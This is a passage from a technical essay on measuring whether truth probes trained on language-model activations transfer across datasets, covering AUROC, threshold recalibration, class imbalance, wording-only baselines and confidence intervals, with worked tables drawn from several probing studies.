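| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
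| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

On HaluEval, chance could explain GPT-2-Large's AUROC, which is close to 0.5, but not the scores of the other five models. Probes trained on HaluEval reach about 0.98 or 0.99 on it. Cho and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions are almost at right angles (absolute cosine 0.08). They describe a below-chance score as the signature of a direction "that is present but pointed elsewhere". They leave HaluEval out of their average.

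"Elsewhere" understates most of these scores. A direction unrelated to the HaluEval labels would give an AUROC of about 0.5. In the normal model, Llama-3.2-1B's 0.18 means that the average correct answer scores 1.3 standard deviations below the average incorrect one, so the direction points partly backwards. The cosine can still be small because it doesn't account for how widely the activations spread. If activations vary strongly along a feature that both directions contain, even a small overlap can have a large effect on AUROC. The cosine for Llama-3.2-1B would be about −0.4 after correcting for spread, assuming that the probe trained on HaluEval is close to the best possible one.

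It is also doubtful that the direction learned from HaluEval represents truth. With GPT-2, the smallest model, a probe trained and tested on HaluEval reaches an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as with Qwen2-7B. On SciQ, the AUROC is only 0.58 with GPT-2 but 0.95 with Qwen2-7B. If separating HaluEval's answers required knowing the facts, the larger model should have a similar advantage there. A simple feature, such as the length or form of the answers, probably separates the two classes. A TruthfulQA probe that responds to this feature in the opposite way would score below 0.5 on HaluEval, whether or not it also detects truth.

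Leaving HaluEval out raises the mean over the six models from 0.52 to 0.60. This makes transfer look better in absolute terms, and so weakens the evidence that probes trained on one dataset transfer badly. Cho and colleagues justify the exclusion partly by HaluEval's format, in which each item combines a question, a passage and an answer. That could be a reasonable ground if they had set the rule in advance. The low score is not a reasonable ground, because dropping datasets on which a probe ranks statements backwards raises any average.

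The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Mistral-7B averages 0.394 over the three remaining datasets, so at least one of them must also be below 0.5, yet it stays in the average. The 0.394 comes from a summary table that does not fully match the results for individual datasets. For Qwen2-1.5B, for example, the summary gives 0.53 and the table above gives 0.65, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

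Including HaluEval in the mean can also mislead. Qwen2-7B scores 0.68 on SciQ and 0.24 on HaluEval, which average to 0.46 and look like guessing, although the direction is informative on both datasets. Replacing every value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value would give a mean of 0.63 for the whole table, but this uses labels from the target dataset to choose the sign, and even a random direction could then never score below 0.5. The separate values are more informative than any of the three means.

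Cho and colleagues also trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a fourth. The average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models in this test, with Mistral-7B going from 0.394 to 0.806. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. These averages also leave out HaluEval, so they don't show whether joint training corrects the reversal there.

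### Models that give wrong answers on cue

The cause of the reversed ranking in HaluEval is unknown. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a low AUROC has a clear meaning. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, they learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit is one too high.

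They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. One analysis used only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe still detects the truth, and an AUROC of 0 means it predicts Bob's wrong answers. The probes mostly followed the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in later layers.

Some of the probes learn without truth labels, so their training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Mallen and colleagues chose the sign using labelled data from the source, except in one comparison where the probes learned from all the data. If they had always chosen the sign using the correct answers to the questions in Bob's test set, no AUROC could have been below 0.5. As a baseline, they drew random directions and set the sign using Alice's easy questions. A slight majority of these directions scored above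 0.5 on Bob's hard questions, so an AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence by itself.

In their most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, they trained one probe on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which scored 0.53, and another on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87. The best method recovered about 75% of the gap between these two scores.

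That percentage becomes unstable when the gap is small. On the dataset about capital cities, the lower and upper reference values are 0.89 and 0.93. Ordinary logistic regression recovered −93% of the gap, although its AUROC was about 0.85, only 0.04 below the lower reference value. On the dataset about book authors, where both reference values round to 0.64, one method recovered −1,459%. Mallen and colleagues limit this problem by averaging the AUROCs before they calculate the percentage.

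They explain their use of AUROC for a different task, in which a detector flags prompts where the model may be answering untruthfully. AUROC is standard for such detectors and avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold. They add that in real use the threshold would depend on how harmful false alarms and missed cases are, and could be hard to choose if the detector was trained only on easy questions. They don't give a separate reason for using AUROC in the transfer tests, but the same argument would apply there. AUROC also makes it easy to compare their seven probing methods, some of which provide only a direction.

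Choosing a threshold is hardest in the situation their experiment is meant to imitate, where people can't check the answers to the hard questions and would have to set the threshold using the easy ones. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.79 allows an accuracy of about 0.72 on an even mix of true and false answers, but only if the scores don't shift between the easy and hard questions.

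## What does accuracy mean after the threshold has been reset on the new data?

If a probe's old threshold fails on a new dataset, a researcher can reset the threshold on that dataset and measure accuracy again. An offset affects this recalibrated accuracy much less than accuracy at the old threshold. But resetting the threshold requires information about the new dataset, which the user of a lie detector may not have. Some methods need only the average activation of the new statements, while others need the label of every statement.

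The table compares several methods in the normal model, where scores for true statements centre on +1.5 and scores for false statements on −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The target is a large dataset with an offset of 3.

| Threshold | Information from the target | Accuracy, 50% true | Accuracy, 90% true | Balanced accuracy, 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source threshold | None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
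| Centring | Mean activation | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Half the statements called true | All scores | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Correct share called true | All scores and the class mix | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| None: the higher-scoring answer of each pair called true | Which answers belong together | 0.98 | – | – |
| Midpoint of a small labelled sample | Labels of four true and four false statements | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
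| Most accurate threshold for the test labels | All labels | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

When half the statements are true, the ways of resetting the threshold all give nearly the same accuracy, except for comparing pairs, which is an easier task. When 90% are true, accuracy ranges from 0.60 to 0.97. The source threshold scores 0.91 on this uneven dataset, only 0.01 more than always answering "true" would.

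### Centring without labels

Of the ways to reset the threshold, centring uses the least information from the target dataset. Marks and Tegmark use it because they study directions. After centring, a probe without a bias gives every dataset an average score of zero, whatever its offset. A threshold of zero then has the same effect as a threshold at the dataset's average score before centring.

The average score is a good threshold only if it lies halfway between the two classes. Suppose a share π of the statements is true, and the average true and false scores lie a distance h above and below the midpoint. The average score of the whole dataset then lies above the midpoint by

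(2π − 1) × h

If scores are centred on +1.5 for true statements and −1.5 for false ones, the mean score is zero for an even mix and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 when 90% of the statements are true. With a threshold of 1.2, the probe correctly classifies only 62% of the true statements but 99.7% of the false ones. Accuracy is 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.997 = 0.66 and balanced accuracy is 0.81, although AUROC is still 0.98.

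Better separation helps only to a limited extent, because the threshold's misplacement grows with h. If the classes are at +5 and −5, a threshold at the midpoint makes almost no errors. Centring a dataset that is 90% true puts the threshold at 4, one standard deviation below the average true score, so 16% of the true statements are classified as false.

Centring therefore replaces the offset with an error of (2π − 1) × h. It improves balanced accuracy only if the offset was larger than this error in absolute size. In the normal model, the error is 0.3 when 60% of the statements are true, and an offset of that size lowers balanced accuracy only slightly. When 90% are true, the error is 1.2, so centring would lower balanced accuracy on a dataset with an offset of 1.

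*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in TALOR, a method for adapting a classifier to new data without labels. The mean of the target data can reflect both the change of domain and the mix of classes, and TALOR subtracts it without separating the two. When only the class mix changed, accuracy fell by at most 0.46 percentage points. Under the normal model, the loss can be far larger for a probe with two classes and one threshold.

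Centring suits Marks and Tegmark's balanced datasets. If they subtract each test set's own mean, as they do for their plots, a high accuracy in their grid supports the claim that the direction transfers, but not that one threshold works for both the training and test datasets. It is also weak evidence of how well the probe would classify a single new statement, which has no dataset mean to subtract.

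### Calling a fixed share of statements true

A researcher can also rank the target statements by score and call the top half true. Marks and Tegmark did this for a baseline that uses no probe. They showed the model a few labelled statements, followed by a new one, and subtracted its probability of answering "FALSE" from its probability of answering "TRUE". They then chose the threshold that labelled half of the statements true, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points. They also tried different numbers of examples and several prompts to maximize performance, but the baseline was still surprisingly weak.

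This reset uses the order of the scores, so a few extreme scores don't move the threshold as they can when a researcher centres the data. But like centring, it fails if the assumed mix is wrong. When a share π of the statements is true and the researcher calls a share q true, accuracy cannot exceed

1 − |π − q|

even if the ranking is perfect. Calling half the statements true in a dataset that is 90% true therefore limits accuracy to 0.60.

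When the threshold is set to accept the correct share of statements as true, the number of false statements accepted equals the number of true statements rejected. In the normal model with 90% true statements, this rule gives an accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.966 for the best possible threshold. However, the rule requires knowing the share. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of image classifiers for childhood pneumonia, includes a threshold rule based on the share of positive cases in the target and describes it as a sensitivity analysis that uses no target labels. The rule doesn't use individual labels, but on most benchmarks the share comes from counting them.

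Low accuracy is easier to interpret after this reset. If half the statements are true and the researcher sets the threshold so that the probe classifies half of all the statements as true, the true-positive and true-negative rates both equal the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.55 then can't come from an excellent direction with a badly placed threshold, because the AUROC is at most 0.80. In the normal model it is about 0.57.

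### Comparing answers to the same question

When a dataset contains several answers to each question, a researcher can skip the threshold and count how often the right answer scores higher than a wrong one. This requires knowing which answers belong to the same question and that only one of them is right.

Comparing the two answers' scores cancels whatever they share, including any effect of the question. Suppose the class averages are +0.5 and −0.5, so that AUROC is 0.76 and the best threshold gives an accuracy of 0.69. If three quarters of the variance within each class comes from the question, and so is shared by both answers, the right answer scores higher in 92% of pairs. If none of it does, the figure is 76%, the same as the AUROC. A probe can therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 0.92 even if it can't classify single statements well at any threshold.

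*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024) uses this scoring in a large transfer study of Llama-2-13b-chat. The study covers 18 datasets, including Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, translations and numbers, film reviews, news topics and multiple-choice science questions. For some datasets, mishajw kept only one right and one wrong answer per question, but the multiple-choice datasets allow up to five answers. Applying eight methods to each dataset at ten layers produced about 1,500 probes, each trained on 400 questions. Testing each probe on every dataset took about 25,000 evaluations.

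The study reports "recovered accuracy", which is a transferred probe's accuracy as a percentage of a reference level, capped at 100%. To set the reference level for each target dataset, mishajw trained probes on that dataset with every method at every layer, picked the one most accurate on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data.

From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 trained on a dataset about the categories of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average. To find it, mishajw compared the probes two at a time, using only datasets that were new to both, and chose the probe with the most wins. Comparing simple averages would have given an unfair advantage to probes trained on datasets that are hard to transfer to, because a probe's own training dataset does not count as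 a transfer test for it. The pairwise comparisons also used validation data, so the search did not inflate the 92.8%.

The percentages are harder to interpret than they look, because guessing also recovers some accuracy. When each question has two possible answers, a guess is right half the time.

| Reference level | Accuracy needed to recover 80% | Share of the gap between guessing and the reference level | Recovered accuracy of guessing |
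|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 55% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 47% | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 30% | 71% |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0% | 80% |

A commenter objected that a random probe would get 100% recovered accuracy, and asked whether the measure favours ineffective probes. mishajw replied that each dataset has a single reference level, set by its best probe, so a random probe would probably do badly. This answers the objection for datasets where the best probe does well. But on a dataset with two answers per question where even the best probe only reaches 0.625, a random direction would still recover about 80%.

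How often this happened depends on the reference levels. In the same reply, mishajw said these levels seemed sensible but were not in the report. The report does give the level for conjunctions of two city statements, 99.3%. The measure Mallen and colleagues used avoids the problem by subtracting a lower reference value first.

Comparing answers does help to explain why transfer was imperfect, because it rules out a badly placed threshold, which can't affect the comparison. mishajw suggests two other explanations. Either other features interfere with the truth direction, or the model represents truth in several different but highly correlated ways. Linear discriminant analysis did better than other methods on its own dataset and worse on new ones. The threshold can't explain that either, so the problem must be the direction it found.

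Two of the 18 datasets, the conjunctions and disjunctions of city statements, have no groups of answers to compare. For these, mishajw used the ROC curve to find the best threshold and reported the accuracy at that threshold. The average over all 18 datasets therefore combines different kinds of accuracy. In the example above, with no variance from the question, the same direction would score 0.76 on pairs and 0.69 at the best threshold.

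The conjunctions stood out from the other city, translation and number datasets, both as a source and as a target. The different scoring is unlikely to be the reason, because it also applied to the disjunctions and can't explain why probes trained on the conjunctions did so well on datasets scored by comparing answers.

### Fitting the threshold on a labelled part

If some target statements have labels, a researcher can use them to choose the threshold and then test the probe on the rest, as Azaria and Mitchell did with their generated sentences. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) does this with neural networks that detect an eye disease from images. It draws 10% of the target images at random, keeping the proportion of healthy and diseased eyes, and finds the Youden threshold on them. It then applies the old and new thresholds to the other 90%, so that both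 results refer to the same images.

A single small sample might give an unusually high or low accuracy, so the study averages the results over 200 random splits. These splits are not independent because they reuse the same images, so the study bases its confidence intervals only on the three training runs of each network. It also tries 5%, 20% and 30% of the images, which can show how much accuracy depends on the number of labels.

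A few labels can be enough to reset the threshold. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained linear probes to detect whether a video model has already seen the evidence it needs to answer a question. On a new benchmark, they kept the direction and layer fixed and refitted only the threshold. With eight labelled videos, they closed 92.7% of the gap to an oracle threshold, the best one the target labels could give. This percentage measures how well the threshold was placed, so accuracy can still be low after the gap has closed if the probe ranks the examples poorly.

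The normal model shows why so few labels can suffice. A researcher who labels n true and n false statements can put the threshold halfway between their average scores. The error in this midpoint has a standard deviation of 1/√(2n), and the expected accuracy on an even mix is

Φ(1.5/√(1 + 1/(2n)))

With four true and four false statements, accuracy is 0.92, close to the maximum of 0.93. Even one of each would give 0.89. Resetting the threshold requires estimating only one number, rather than the thousands needed to learn a new direction. The Youden threshold usually needs more labels than the midpoint because it varies more from sample to sample.

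The labels must include both classes, which is hard if one is rare. Eight statements drawn at random from a dataset that is 90% true would all be true 43% of the time. To find four false ones, a researcher would have to label about 40 statements on average. The glaucoma study draws its sample by class, which a researcher can't do directly without labels for the whole dataset.

The original threshold also depends on which statements are used to set it. A probe with thousands of weights can separate its training statements almost perfectly, so their scores are a poor guide to the scores of new statements. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) address this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, where they train probes to detect errors in earlier steps of an arithmetic problem. They divide the data into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, repeating until every example has a score from a probe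 that did not train on it. They choose the Youden threshold from these scores.

Goel and colleagues then fit the final probe to all the data, so its threshold comes from slightly different probes. They also note that near-duplicate problems may end up in both the training and the test part. As a check, they kept all versions of a problem in the same part, and the probes still detected the errors. For truth probes, a statement and its negation should stay in the same part for the same reason.

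A researcher can use the same method on a target dataset, choosing the threshold on four fifths of the labelled statements, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been tested. Every statement then contributes to the accuracy, but none helps to choose the threshold used on it. The result supports the claim that the probe works on this kind of data once someone has labelled that many examples. It does not show how the probe would do on a dataset without labels.

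### Choosing the best threshold on the test labels

Some papers choose the threshold that works best on the test set and report accuracy on the same statements. This accuracy is too high on average, because the threshold also fits chance features of the sample.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a worthless score. Take n true and n false statements and sort them by a score that has nothing to do with truth, so every order of the labels is equally likely. As the threshold moves down the list, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate rises by 1/n at each true statement and falls by 1/n at each false one. It starts and ends at zero, and the researcher picks its highest point along the way. The expected balanced accuracy there is

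½ + [4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1]/(4n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n statements from 2n.

| Statements per class | Expected balanced accuracy of a worthless score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

With 50 statements per class, we would expect an accuracy of 0.56 from a direction that contains no information. If the researcher can also swap the probe's two answers, the expected accuracy rises to about 0.58. Choosing the best of 32 layers on the same labels would raise it to about 0.64 if the layers gave unrelated scores. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the actual increase is smaller.

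Resetting the threshold on the test data also overstates the accuracy of useful scores. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias on real data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and found the Youden threshold in every sample. This overstated the true-positive rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The true-negative rate stayed within one point of the correct value, so balanced accuracy in the samples of 100 was about 3 points too high. A threshold fixed in advance did not overstate accuracy.

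A threshold chosen using the test labels can still be informative if the researcher presents it as an upper limit. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* calls such a threshold an invalid oracle and uses it only to measure the gap from a threshold chosen on validation data. The oracle threshold's balanced accuracy was 0.083 higher on average. Part of this gain is accuracy that the validation threshold loses on different data, and part is the bias described above. With a large test set, the bias is small, and nearly all of the gain comes from correcting the misplaced threshold.

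The bias matters most when a comparison sets thresholds by different rules for different methods. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared truth probes with other ways of detecting false answers, using three language models and four datasets of 400 items each. The probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the other methods each used their Youden threshold. One of those methods, INSIDE, has the model write ten continuations of a prompt and measures how much their activations differ. The table gives averages over the three models. Its third column gives the highest accuracy that the probe's AUROC allows in the normal model.

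| Dataset | Probe: AUROC | Probe: best possible accuracy | Probe: accuracy at 0.5 | INSIDE: AUROC | INSIDE: accuracy at Youden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| FEVER | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic statements | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The mixed rules favour the rival methods. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, INSIDE has an AUROC of 0.50 but an accuracy of 0.53, which is the accuracy an uninformative score would get with 200 statements per class. INSIDE could hardly do better in this test, because it processes only the prompt and not the answer whose truth is in question. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and attributes the method's poor results to it.

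The probes, by contrast, probably lost some accuracy at the fixed threshold. The loss seems to be one or two percentage points on most datasets and about five on the synthetic statements, where AUROC is close to 1 but accuracy is only 0.94.

The probes had an advantage of their own, since Aiersilan reports each one at the layer with the highest AUROC. This probably made little difference, because using one fixed layer per model would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. The linear probes were at least 11 percentage points more accurate than the best rival in every combination, so a uniform rule would not change the winner.

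Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, which leaves little room for an offset. In a transfer test, using different threshold rules for different probes could determine which one scores higher. In the normal model with an offset of 1.5 and equal numbers of true and false statements, a probe has an accuracy of 0.75 at the source threshold and 0.93 at the best threshold for the test labels. One of two identical probes could therefore appear 18 points better only because the researcher tuned its threshold.

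## Which figures together show whether a truth direction transfers?

Four figures for the same target are usually enough to tell a direction that fails from a threshold that fails, but a single figure is not. The table shows one probe tested on five invented targets. On its source dataset, the probe has an accuracy of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.98, and its scores follow the normal model.

| Pattern on the target | Share true | Source-threshold accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recalibrated accuracy | AUROC | Reading |
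|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Direction and threshold both carry over |
| Pure offset | 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Only the direction carries over |
| Misleading class mix | 90% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | The accuracy comes from the mix |
| Lost separation | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | The direction barely separates the classes, and no threshold helps |
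| Reversed direction | 50% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.02 | False statements score above true ones |

The recalibrated accuracies use the best threshold for an unlimited sample, with high scores still counting as true.

AUROC is the best place to start. If it is close to its value on the source, the direction works on the target, and any gap between balanced and recalibrated accuracy comes from the threshold. If it is near 0.5, the direction does not rank the target's statements, and a high accuracy must have another cause. In the third row, true and false statements both average +1.5, so the probe accepts 93% of each. Its accuracy reaches 0.85 only because 90% of the statements are true. Resetting the threshold raises accuracy to 0.90, which is what always answering "true" would give. On a target with uneven classes, a researcher therefore needs the balanced accuracy both before and after recalibration.

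### One target dataset, from counts to verdict

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on city sentences and tests it on 200 statements about chemical elements, 140 of them true. The threshold is 0. On held-out city sentences, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.98. Its scores on the new statements are:

| Score | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 50 | 0 |
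| 3 to 4 | 45 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Below 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 140 | 60 |

At the source threshold, the probe labels all 140 true statements as true but only 12 of the 60 false ones as false. Source-threshold accuracy is 152/200 = 0.76. The true-positive rate is 1 and the true-negative rate is 0.20, so balanced accuracy is 0.60.

For AUROC, we count the true statements that score above each false one, and count those in the same band as half. Each of the three false statements between 3 and 4 has 50 true statements above it and 45 in its own band, which makes 72.5. The total over all bands is

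3 × 72.5 + 5 × 110 + 16 × 130.5 + 24 × 138 + 12 × 140 = 7,847.5

out of 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs, so AUROC is 0.93.

To recalibrate, the researcher labels another ten true and ten false statements about elements, none of which are among the 200. The true statements score 3.3 on average and the false ones 0.7, so the new threshold is the midpoint, 2. The probe now accepts 125 of the 140 true statements and rejects 52 of the 60 false ones. Recalibrated accuracy is 177/200 = 0.885, and recalibrated balanced accuracy is 0.88.

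The direction transfers with a small loss, but the threshold does not transfer. Balanced accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, from 0.93 to 0.60, and the new threshold recovers 28 of them. The other five points accompany a drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives this AUROC a standard error of about 0.017, so the small loss of separation is probably real. Reporting only the accuracy of 0.76, against a majority baseline of 0.70, would have made the direction look almost worthless.

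### Patterns that stay ambiguous

Separation may be low because the probe has the wrong direction or because the model barely distinguishes true from false on the target dataset. A probe trained on the target helps distinguish these causes, and Marks and Tegmark include one as a reference, using logistic regression. A less direct check is to train on the difficult dataset and test elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues' medical probes reached an AUROC of only 0.56 when trained on MedQA and tested on MedMCQA. But probes trained on MedMCQA reached 0.67 on MMLU-medical, the same as probes trained on MedQA. The MedMCQA activations therefore contain a usable signal, and at least part of the failure comes from the probe's direction.

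Four figures of 0.50 on a balanced target could mean that the direction contains no information. They could also come from a target that combines two groups of statements, such as affirmative and negated ones, if the probe ranks one group correctly and the other backwards. If true and false statements average +1.5 and −1.5 in one group and the reverse in the other, the pooled true scores have exactly the same distribution as the pooled false ones. The two strong effects are then undetectable at any threshold or from the pooled AUROC, but the AUROC computed separately for each group would be 0.98 and 0.02.

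Class imbalance in the source dataset can look like an offset between the datasets, because training on mostly true statements lowers the probe's threshold. The true-positive and true-negative rates on held-out source statements usually distinguish the two. If the probe accepts too many false statements on both the source and the target, its threshold was too low before the transfer.

Even full transfer does not establish that the direction represents truth, because any feature that correlates with truth in both datasets gives the same four high figures.

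### A real reversal: larger_than to smaller_than

Marks and Tegmark trained a mass-mean probe on larger_than and tested it on smaller_than, where its accuracy was 0.07 with LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 with the 70B model. They report only accuracies, but the 13B accuracy is low enough to show that the probe's direction is reversed on smaller_than. An offset can't explain an accuracy that low, because they centre their data and the datasets are balanced.

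The accuracy also limits the AUROC, whatever the shape of the score distributions. Every true statement that the probe rejects scores below every false statement that it accepts, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TPR)(1 − TNR)

With equal classes and an accuracy of 0.07, the true positive and true negative rates add up to 0.14. The product of the false positive and false negative rates is then at least 0.86, so AUROC is at most 0.14.

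Marks and Tegmark's plots of the larger_than and smaller_than activations, projected onto their main axes of variation, are consistent with this. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets. In the 7B model, the statements cluster instead by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty".

In larger_than, a statement is true exactly when its first number is the larger one, so no training method can separate "true" from "first number larger" using that dataset alone. In smaller_than, the two are opposites. The 0.07 therefore suggests that the 13B probe learned the order of the numbers, and it does not show that the model lacks a truth direction. After training on both number datasets, where the order of the numbers no longer predicts the label, the probe reached 0.97 on Spanish translations.

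The 70B result is harder to explain. In the plots for that model, the two datasets separate along a common direction, yet the probe is barely better than guessing on smaller_than. This may be because the plots use both datasets, while the probe's direction comes from larger_than alone. That direction could reflect truth and number order almost equally, so that the two reinforce each other on larger_than and cancel on smaller_than. If the centring put the threshold midway between the classes, an accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 in the normal model. This assumption would be unnecessary if the AUROC had been published.

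### Why 0.5 is not always the right floor

The accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing about truth depends on the dataset. Random guessing is right half the time on a balanced dataset, but on an uneven one, always guessing the majority class is right more often. Even on a balanced dataset, such a probe can score above or below 0.5 if the wording of the statements predicts the labels.

Garg estimates this effect with classifiers that have no access to a language model. Their inputs are single words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of two to four characters, weighted so that common ones count for less. Garg tries a linear classifier, two kinds of boosted decision trees and a small neural network, and picks the one that does best on held-out statements from the source dataset. The chosen classifier then labels the target dataset without further training, and its accuracy there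 is the transfer floor.

Within a single dataset, the wording-only accuracy is close to 0.5 for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including both city datasets. It is 0.62 for CommonClaim, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.65, so a probe's score of 0.65 on held-out CommonClaim statements would be very little evidence that it detects more than wording. The wording-only accuracy is 0.97 on smaller_than and 0.99 on larger_than.

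Across datasets, the floor, which is the wording-only classifier's score, depends on whether the wording cues in the training data still predict truth in the test data. After training on both number datasets, this classifier scores 0.49 on the Spanish translations, while both probes score 0.97. After training on both city datasets, it scores 0.50 on the negated translations, while the probes score 0.96 and 0.99. The 95% intervals for these two floors run from about 0.45 to 0.55. With the ceiling set to 1, the probes close 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the translations and up to 98% on the negated translations.

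The floor for transfer from larger_than to smaller_than is 0.00 because the cues reverse. Garg doesn't calculate a share of the gap when the floor is well below chance, because guessing would already cover much of it. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the 70B probe's score of 0.55 would cover 55% of the gap, but guessing would cover 50%.

From cities to neg_cities, the floor is 0.35. It is below chance because the boosted trees that set it had memorised city-country pairs from the training data, and every pair reappears in neg_cities with the opposite label. The choice of boosted trees was almost arbitrary, since no wording-only classifier could predict the labels of unseen pairs. The linear classifier, which had memorised less, scored 0.47. The same overlap could lower a truth probe's score, so the 70B probe's 0.37 in this test would be easier to interpret if the negated test sentences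 used only pairs that the probe had not trained on.

Garg concludes that wording cannot explain why truth probes transfer across datasets, and that training and testing within the number datasets shows little beyond what the text alone would show. These findings support Marks and Tegmark's claim about truth directions but narrow the evidence for it. Garg also stresses that the comparison tests what a probe can decode, not whether the model uses that information.

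The wording-only floor does not rule out the possibility that a probe relies on how probable a text is. A language model's activations contain this information, but a classifier trained on a few thousand short statements cannot learn it. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text were accurate on sp_en_trans, where true statements are also more probable, so the 0.97 there could partly reflect probability. The results of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations are stronger evidence, because false statements are generally more probable in that dataset.

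A floor also needs to be measured with the same metric as the probe it is compared with. Garg's floors are accuracies at the source threshold, and a wording-only classifier can have an offset too. If it labelled every Spanish sentence true, its accuracy would be about 0.5 however well it ranked them. A classifier trained on number comparisons is unlikely to learn anything useful about Spanish vocabulary, but its AUROC would show whether it ranks true Spanish sentences above false ones.

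### Intervals for statements that come in pairs

Many truth datasets contain a true and a false version of each fact, so 200 statements may cover only 100 facts. Mishra and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling the facts with replacement 1,000 times, keeping both versions of each fact together, and recalculating AUROC each time. They argue that treating the versions as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

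Whether it does depends on how the two versions are related. If a probe has the same accuracy p on both classes, and r is the correlation between being right on one version of a fact and being right on the other, the standard error of accuracy over n facts is

√[p(1 − p)(1 + r)/(2n)]

With 100 facts, each in a true and a false version, and an accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is 0.032 if the probe's results on the two versions are independent. If the model has learned some facts well and others not at all, the probe will tend to be right on both versions or wrong on both. A correlation of r = 0.5 between the results raises the standard error to 0.040. But a question may also raise or lower the scores of both its answers. A probe that wrongly accepts the false answer is then more likely to be right about the true one, and r = −0.4 lowers the standard error to 0.025.

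The second effect seems stronger in some of their data. For Gemma-2-2B on clinical notes, AUROC is 0.61, and resampling facts gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.66. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes independent statements, gives a wider interval of 0.53 to 0.69. Resampling by fact is the right method because it gives a suitable interval whichever effect is stronger.

The confidence interval for smaller_than should be computed by resampling numbers rather than pairs, because the dataset's 1,980 statements use only 45 different numbers, each of which appears in 88 statements. If the statements were independent, the 70B probe's score of 0.55 would be more than four standard errors above 0.5, but a few numbers with unusual activations could account for much of that difference.

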